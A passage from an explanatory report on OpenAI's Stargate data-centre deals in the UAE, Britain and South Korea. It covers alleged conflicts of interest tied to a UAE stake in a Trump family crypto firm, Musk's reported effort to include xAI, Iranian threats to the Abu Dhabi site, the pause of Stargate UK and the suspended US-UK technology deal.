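Some people also had ties to both sides. Fiacc Larkin, an executive at G42, became World Liberty's chief strategic adviser in January 2025 and kept his job at G42. Witkoff still had a financial interest in World Liberty in August, according to a disclosure document. Several administration officials told The New York Times that he had supported the UAE in the chip debate, although federal ethics rules bar officials from taking part in matters that could benefit their families.

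Sacks had a separate conflict of interest. An Abu Dhabi state fund now under Sheikh Tahnoon was an early investor in Craft Ventures, the investment firm where Sacks still worked. The White House counsel gave him a waiver on 31 March, on the grounds that AI shares made up less than 2 per cent of his holdings and that he was selling most of what remained.

This account comes from documents, company statements and interviews, but the claim that crypto money was traded for chips is an inference from it. The New York Times wrote in September 2025 that there was "no evidence" that anyone had explicitly offered one deal for the other. It did not report the $500 million stake, which became public four months later. The stake makes the conflict of interest much larger and shows that it began before the chip talks, but it does not prove an exchange.

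Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, called the sale of the stake "corruption, plain and simple" when it came to light. The White House and the companies have denied this, and The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump family crypto firm sold major stake to UAE investment firm* (2026) gives their replies most fully. World Liberty called any link to the chip decision "100% false" and said neither Trump nor Witkoff had a role in the sale. The White House said a trust managed by Trump's children holds his assets, so "there are no conflicts of interest". A person close to Witkoff said officials had briefed Witkoff on the G42 negotiations but he had taken no part in them. MGX told The New York Times that it had compared several stablecoins and chosen USD1 for business reasons.

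These replies mostly answer the accusation that the two sides struck a bargain, which critics have not proved. They are weaker on the conflict of interest, which exists even without a bargain. Trump still benefits from the trust, so a decision that pleased Sheikh Tahnoon also pleased a major investor in Trump's business.

The Senate Democrats' list of ten policy actions that helped the UAE is less persuasive than it looks. The repeal of the AI Diffusion Rule, for instance, affected buyers around the world. Sacks had an argument for selling chips to the Gulf that did not depend on World Liberty, and Saudi Arabia and Qatar obtained chips as well. The UAE also asked the United States to approve a factory on its soil run by TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, but the final deal did not include one.

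The dispute was still growing in late 2026. In June, Senate Democrats accused Trump of letting foreign money influence security policy (IANS, *US Senate Democrats allege UAE investments influenced Trump policy*, 2026). In October, a shareholder in Circle, a competing stablecoin company, sued Trump and World Liberty, alleging that they had profited illegally from $2 billion in UAE-linked deals and that the payments to Trump violated the Constitution. World Liberty replied that it follows all American laws (Henderson, *Trump Crypto Lawsuit Targets $2B in UAE Deals*, 2026). In November, a Democratic lawmaker again raised the timing of the stake (IBTimes UK, *Trump Family's $500 Million Crypto Deal Faces Fresh Questions*, 2026).

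None of this reporting makes OpenAI a party to the crypto deals. Its link to them is G42, the builder of Stargate UAE.

### Musk's attempt to join the Abu Dhabi deal

The other charge of private advantage concerns Elon Musk. According to The Wall Street Journal, as summarised in TechRepublic's *Musk Tried to Torpedo OpenAI UAE Deal Unless His Company Was Included* (2025), he tried to block the data centre unless xAI, his own AI company and a competitor of OpenAI, had a part in it. Musk had spent close to $300 million to help elect Trump and was working in the administration in May 2025. He was also suing OpenAI at the time.

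CNBC confirmed the outline with its own source, in an article that Newsio reposted. The source said Musk had argued that Trump would not approve the deal. A senior White House official said, more mildly, that Musk had raised concerns about the government treating all AI companies fairly. The White House press secretary praised the agreement without mentioning the quarrel. OpenAI declined to comment, and Musk did not respond.

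Musk was a very large donor with a government post, but he could not get xAI a place in Stargate UAE, which the partners announced without it. Still, in his reported argument he assumed that a company's project in Abu Dhabi depended on the president's personal approval, and the people involved took the argument seriously enough to deal with his complaints before going ahead.

CNBC reported that this delayed the announcement by several days. Without Musk, it would probably have come less than a week after Trump's appearance in Abu Dhabi. The companies may even have planned to make it while he was still in the Gulf.

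## Washington's part in the deals and what became of them

The Abu Dhabi campus needed Washington's approval because its chips required export licences, and the US government had also agreed the framework behind it. With Britain and South Korea, Washington signed only the non-binding Technology Prosperity Deals.

### Would the companies have signed anyway?

OpenAI and Abu Dhabi were in business together before Trump's Gulf tour. Sheikh Tahnoon's investment firm MGX was one of the four partners that unveiled the American Stargate project in January 2025, according to TelecomTV's *Stargate lands in South Korea*. Their interest in a deal therefore predated the diplomacy, which secured permission for it. The diplomacy probably also determined the scale, since the Biden administration had allowed G42 only a small number of chips. According to a Reuters report carried in The Straits Times, *UAE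 revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), the UAE got access to American chips in return for agreeing to cut its AI ties with China and invest in Stargate's American data centres. OpenAI could not have granted that access itself. Another administration might have licensed a smaller project later, but the one announced in May 2025 needed the Trump administration's approval.

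The British project probably didn't need such help. OpenAI had signed its memorandum with the British government two months before the state visit, and Nvidia and Nscale had commercial reasons to take part. The visit gave the partners a date and an audience for their announcement. It may also have rushed them, which would help explain why OpenAI promised so little.

Even the timing of OpenAI's South Korean deals had little to do with Trump. OpenAI announced its agreements four weeks before he arrived, while other companies saved their announcements for the Asia-Pacific leaders' meeting at the end of October. The Korea Times' *AI, chip partnerships shape APEC 2025 outcomes* (2025) reports that Nvidia said it would supply 260,000 of its Blackwell chips to Korean companies and the government, and that Amazon Web Services announced its $5 billion investment in data centres. OpenAI needed memory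 chips, and that was enough reason for it to make its own deal.

### Seven announcements and seven leaders

OpenAI also announced large partnerships in countries that Trump did not visit for the announcements. It announced Stargate Norway in late July 2025, OpenAI for Germany on 24 September and a letter of intent for a data centre in Argentina on 10 October. It announced OpenAI for India in February 2026, at an AI summit in New Delhi that Trump did not attend. The table counts only in-person meetings.

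| Country | OpenAI's announcement | Meeting between Trump and the country's leader within two weeks |
|---|---|---|
| UAE | 22 May 2025 | Yes, 15 May in Abu Dhabi |
| Norway | Late July 2025 | No |
| UK | 16 September 2025 | Yes, 18 September at Chequers |
| Germany | 24 September 2025 | No |
| South Korea | 1 October 2025 | No, the state visit was on 29 October |
| Argentina | 10 October 2025 | Yes, 14 October at the White House |
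| India | February 2026 | No |

Three of the seven countries' deals came within two weeks of a presidential trip. But two of them, the Emirati and British deals, attracted attention because of that timing, so they cannot also serve as evidence of a general pattern. Among the other five countries, one deal came within two weeks of a trip.

One match in five could easily be chance. If a leader meets Trump once a year, the day of the meeting and the two weeks on either side cover 29 days, or about 8 per cent of the year. With five countries, the probability of at least one match is about 34 per cent. Argentina's chance of a match was higher than 8 per cent because President Javier Milei also met Trump in New York on 23 September, so any announcement between 9 September and 28 October would have counted.

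The sample has other weaknesses. The two-week limit is arbitrary, and a four-week limit would add South Korea. Including OpenAI's smaller agreements, such as those with Malta and Chile, would also change the share. And the dates don't show whether a summit produced a deal or a company had already finished it and waited for the summit to announce it. The evidence on licences is much better, and it points only to the UAE.

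### Abu Dhabi during the Iran war

The largest threat to Stargate UAE turned out to be military. In February 2026 the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, which answered their airstrikes by firing missiles and drones at Gulf neighbours that host American forces. In March the attacks damaged two Amazon Web Services data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain. Six months later Amazon was still reporting disruption to its cloud services in the region.

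In April Iran's armed forces named Stargate UAE as a possible target in a video that included a purported map of the building site, with the caption "Nothing stays hidden from our sight". Two people familiar with the project confirmed to Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, outside Abu Dhabi. The base hosts American troops, and Iran had targeted it during the war. The campus got its chips through its American connection, which also made it a more attractive target.

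By September the UAE was revising its plans, according to six people who spoke to Reuters, among them an American official and a Western diplomat. Four of the six said the project would now probably become a network of data centres across the country instead of a single campus. Officials were considering several kinds of protection:

- interceptors for drones and missiles, and electronic jamming equipment
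- blast-resistant concrete, with extra backup power and cooling
- building some facilities underground
- putting the most sensitive data, including the military's, inside mountains in the north and north-east

Reuters could not establish how close the authorities were to a final plan or how the changes would affect costs and dates. G42 replied that work was "progressing as planned" and that it continuously reviewed the project's details. OpenAI said it was making "good progress on the infrastructure and adoption priorities". Neither company denied the redesign. Their statements are compatible with Reuters' report, because its sources expected the first phase to go ahead on the existing site with added protection and only the later phases to move.

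State-backed companies kept working on the campus through the war and took measures to protect their workers at its height, according to people familiar with the matter cited in *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026), an article in the Saudi business daily Al-Eqtisadiah.

The partners promised the first 200 megawatts in 2026. There is no sign that this capacity was running by early December, though it could still open before the year ends. In June, TradeArabia's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi* (2026) expected the first phase to be operating by the end of the year, and EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* repeated the forecast on 26 October. On 17 November, a newswire release, IT Business Net's *Abu Dhabi’s 1 GW AI Campus Needs More Power* (2026), said only that the capacity was "supposed to be live this year". The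 first phase would be a fifth of Stargate UAE and 4 per cent of the full campus.

The price is now clearer and higher than expected. Reuters puts the cost of the 1-gigawatt Stargate UAE at $30 billion, whereas the source Axios quoted in May 2025 had expected $8 billion to $10 billion to go to the Gulf.

OpenAI's other business in the UAE has grown in the meantime. Lee (2026), in *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*, reported in November that the company had signed agreements in Abu Dhabi on energy, investment and public services. Funds in the region were also reportedly discussing joining a financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion. If they invest, the UAE will have more leverage over OpenAI, because the company will need the Gulf for money as well as for a site.

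### OpenAI pauses Stargate UK

On 9 April 2026 OpenAI paused its British project. It said it would go ahead "when the right conditions such as regulation and the cost of energy" made long-term investment possible, and gave no date. The British government called the decision disappointing and said it was still talking to the company.

Industrial users in Britain pay more than four times as much for electricity as those in the United States, Norway, Sweden or Finland, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI pauses Stargate UK* (2026). A data centre takes 18 to 24 months to build, but a grid connection takes three to eight years. The queue of connection requests grew from 41 gigawatts in November 2024 to 125 gigawatts in June 2025, of which data centres accounted for an estimated 75 gigawatts.

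OpenAI did not specify which regulation it meant, but The Next Web takes this to be copyright law. The British government had wanted to let AI developers train on copyrighted works unless the owners opted out, but most respondents to its consultation rejected the idea, and ministers put off any change in the law. A company with a data centre in Britain might face copyright claims there that it would not face at home.

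Both reasons already applied when OpenAI announced the project in September 2025. British power was expensive, the queue for grid connections had tripled, and the copyright question was unsettled. These reasons explain why the project was a poor investment better than they explain why OpenAI changed its mind in April.

OpenAI's finances had changed more. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Pauses Stargate UK Data Center Citing Energy Costs* (2026) linked the pause to the company's effort to rein in its spending plans before a share listing. Days earlier, OpenAI had closed a $122 billion funding round that valued it at $852 billion, and investors tend to scrutinize open-ended foreign projects when a company is about to list. Semafor described the pause as part of a wider retreat, in which OpenAI was not planning to expand its main Stargate site in Texas and had shut down its AI video app to concentrate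 on coding and business customers. The Next Web partly disagrees and considers the British pause a geographic exception, since construction in the United States was continuing. High energy costs and a tighter budget probably combined to cause the pause, because a company that has to cut spending will start where power costs most.

OpenAI had committed only to explore taking chips in the first quarter of 2026, so it broke no promise by pausing. It announced the pause nine days after that quarter ended.

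Nothing suggests that the project has restarted, and Nscale, its British partner, has since lost a bigger customer. In October 2026 Microsoft withdrew from a 2025 agreement to lease computing capacity at a data centre Nscale was planning in Loughton, north-east of London (AFP, in Deccan Chronicle, *Microsoft Pulls Out of UK Data Centre Deal, Setback for AI Ambitions*, 2026). Nscale says it remains committed to building there, but the site will not get grid power until the 2030s, according to Ingham (2026) in *Microsoft pulls out of Nscale's £2bn Loughton AI data centre*. This lends some support to OpenAI's complaint about British conditions. Microsoft had made by far the largest pledge of any technology company during the state visit, so the difficulty extends well beyond OpenAI.

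### South Korea: still under discussion

In February 2026, South Korea's science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, told a parliamentary hearing that OpenAI, Samsung SDS and SK Telecom were preparing to start construction of two data centres in March. Joint ventures would build one in the south-western province of Jeonnam and the other in the eastern city of Pohang. Each would begin with 20 megawatts, a tenth of the first stage in Abu Dhabi.

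The companies were less definite than the minister. SK Telecom said the date was still under review and Samsung SDS declined to comment, according to Reuters' *OpenAI, Samsung SDS and SK Telecom set to start building data centres* (2026). An OpenAI official said it was "difficult to confirm the timing". An official in Bae's ministry described the project as "only at the first step", according to The Asia Business Daily's *OpenAI Accelerates Collaboration with Samsung and SK*.

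In September Kim Kyoung-hoon, who runs OpenAI's Korean business, confirmed the delay. Kim told reporters that the talks were taking longer than expected because the technology had advanced and OpenAI now needs a somewhat different data centre from the one it had in mind in October 2025 (안, 2026, *삼성·SK와 짓는 '스타게이트 코리아'*, in Korean). Kim hoped to have good news soon but gave no date and no figures for purchases of memory chips, the part of the agreements that mattered most to Samsung and SK hynix.

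That explanation is plausible, since a 20-megawatt centre looks small beside what OpenAI has sought elsewhere. But OpenAI was able to settle on a design in Malaysia. It signed a multi-year agreement with the Australian company Firmus to become the anchor customer of two AI data centres there, as the Russian site ServerNews reported in ServerNews' *Firmus развернёт для OpenAI ИИ ЦОД в Малайзии* (2026). (The American export rule of November 2026 covers Malaysia, so Washington may have a say in that project too.)

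OpenAI's Korean partners have also gone ahead with other data centres. SK Telecom is building one in Ulsan with Amazon Web Services that should open in the second half of 2027. SK's chairman said in September that the centre's planned expansion was nearing 900 megawatts (Lee, 2026, *SK chairman says Ulsan AI data center expansion nearing 900 megawatts*). Samsung SDS broke ground in Gumi on a 60-megawatt centre for other Samsung companies and outside customers. Nam (2026) describes it as the first step in a 60 trillion won investment plan for the region, in *Samsung SDS breaks ground on AI data center in Gumi*. Both groups evidently can find land, power and money for data centres in South Korea, but they have no agreement with OpenAI on what to build.

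Software has moved faster. Samsung SDS is the Korean pilot partner for Daybreak, OpenAI's cybersecurity programme, which Kim expects to reach more companies if the trial goes well. A pilot doesn't need a building or a grid connection, and either side can stop it cheaply.

### The suspended deal between London and Washington

The US government suspended its own technology agreement with Britain four months before OpenAI paused Stargate UK. The two decisions were separate, and the suspension neither stopped an OpenAI data centre nor kept chips from one.

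British officials confirmed the suspension in mid-December 2025. According to Free Malaysia Today's *US pauses US$40bil technology deal with Britain*, a Reuters report, American officials were frustrated by Britain's online safety rules, digital services tax and restrictions on food imports. ITPro's *UK’s ‘Tech Prosperity Deal' with US hits rocky ground* adds complaints about trade barriers in cars, pharmaceuticals and steel. Most of these issues have nothing to do with AI, and the British side objected that Washington wanted concessions in areas of trade outside the technology partnership, as Washington Examiner's *US pauses ‘historic’ technology agreement with UK over trade concerns* (2025) reported.

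The memorandum had made such a move easy. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, invoked Section III, which ties the memorandum to progress on the wider trade deal. He wrote that Britain would have to make "substantial progress" in the trade talks before work could resume. The text does not define progress or say who judges it, so the United States could halt cooperation at once without withdrawing, which could have taken 180 days. It could also keep the agreement in place and offer to resume cooperation later.

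Britain's public response was mild. A spokesman for Keir Starmer, then prime minister, spoke of "live negotiations" and said it was natural for countries to put their own interests first. Ministers insisted they would not bargain away digital regulation or the tax, and that an earlier tariff deal had let in more American beef without lowering British standards. Peter Kyle, the business and trade secretary, had been in Washington the week before, and the two sides agreed to continue talks in January. After Kratsios's statement, the government said it wanted to resume work "as quickly as possible", according to Free Malaysia Today's *UK looks to restart cooperation after US suspends tech deal*.

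BISI's analysis of the episode, *US-UK Tech Prosperity Deal*, argues that Britain had more at stake than the United States. Britain needed the deal to show that it was still attractive to investors after Brexit. The United States regarded Britain as one partner among many and could use the suspension to warn France, Italy and Spain about their own digital taxes. BISI thought Britain might make concessions on regulation but keep its digital tax, and would look harder for partners in Europe and Asia.

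Britain did start looking for other partners. In June 2026 Kyle proposed a technology partnership with the European Union similar to the American one (Martuscelli, 2026, *UK business secretary moots tech deal with EU*). By September Trump's trade envoy was accusing London of choosing "Brussels over America", in the words of a Euronews headline (2026).

Britain has been less firm on the tax than BISI expected. The Trump administration renewed its threat of 100 per cent tariffs over digital taxes and said it was "not a bluff". *U.K. Signals Willingness to Reconsider Digital Services Tax After Trump Tariff Threat* (Ventura, 2026) reports that the British government signalled in August that it might reconsider the tax. Days before Andy Burnham succeeded Starmer as prime minister, British diplomats had also assured Trump's officials that Burnham would not target American technology firms, according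 to PoliticsHome's *UK Diplomats Sought To Reassure US Over Tech Policy* (2026).

RUSI's analysts warned in 2025 that reliance on American technology investment could weaken Britain's power to regulate, and these events lend that warning more support. But the threat that swayed the British government was a tariff on British exports, and Washington could have made that threat even if no American company had promised Britain a data centre.

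Talks on the technology deal had restarted by February 2026, two months before OpenAI's pause, so the suspension of talks probably did not cause the pause. The talks have made little progress. In late October, Kirkwood (2026), in *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions*, called the revival "partial", with the digital tax and online safety rules still unresolved.
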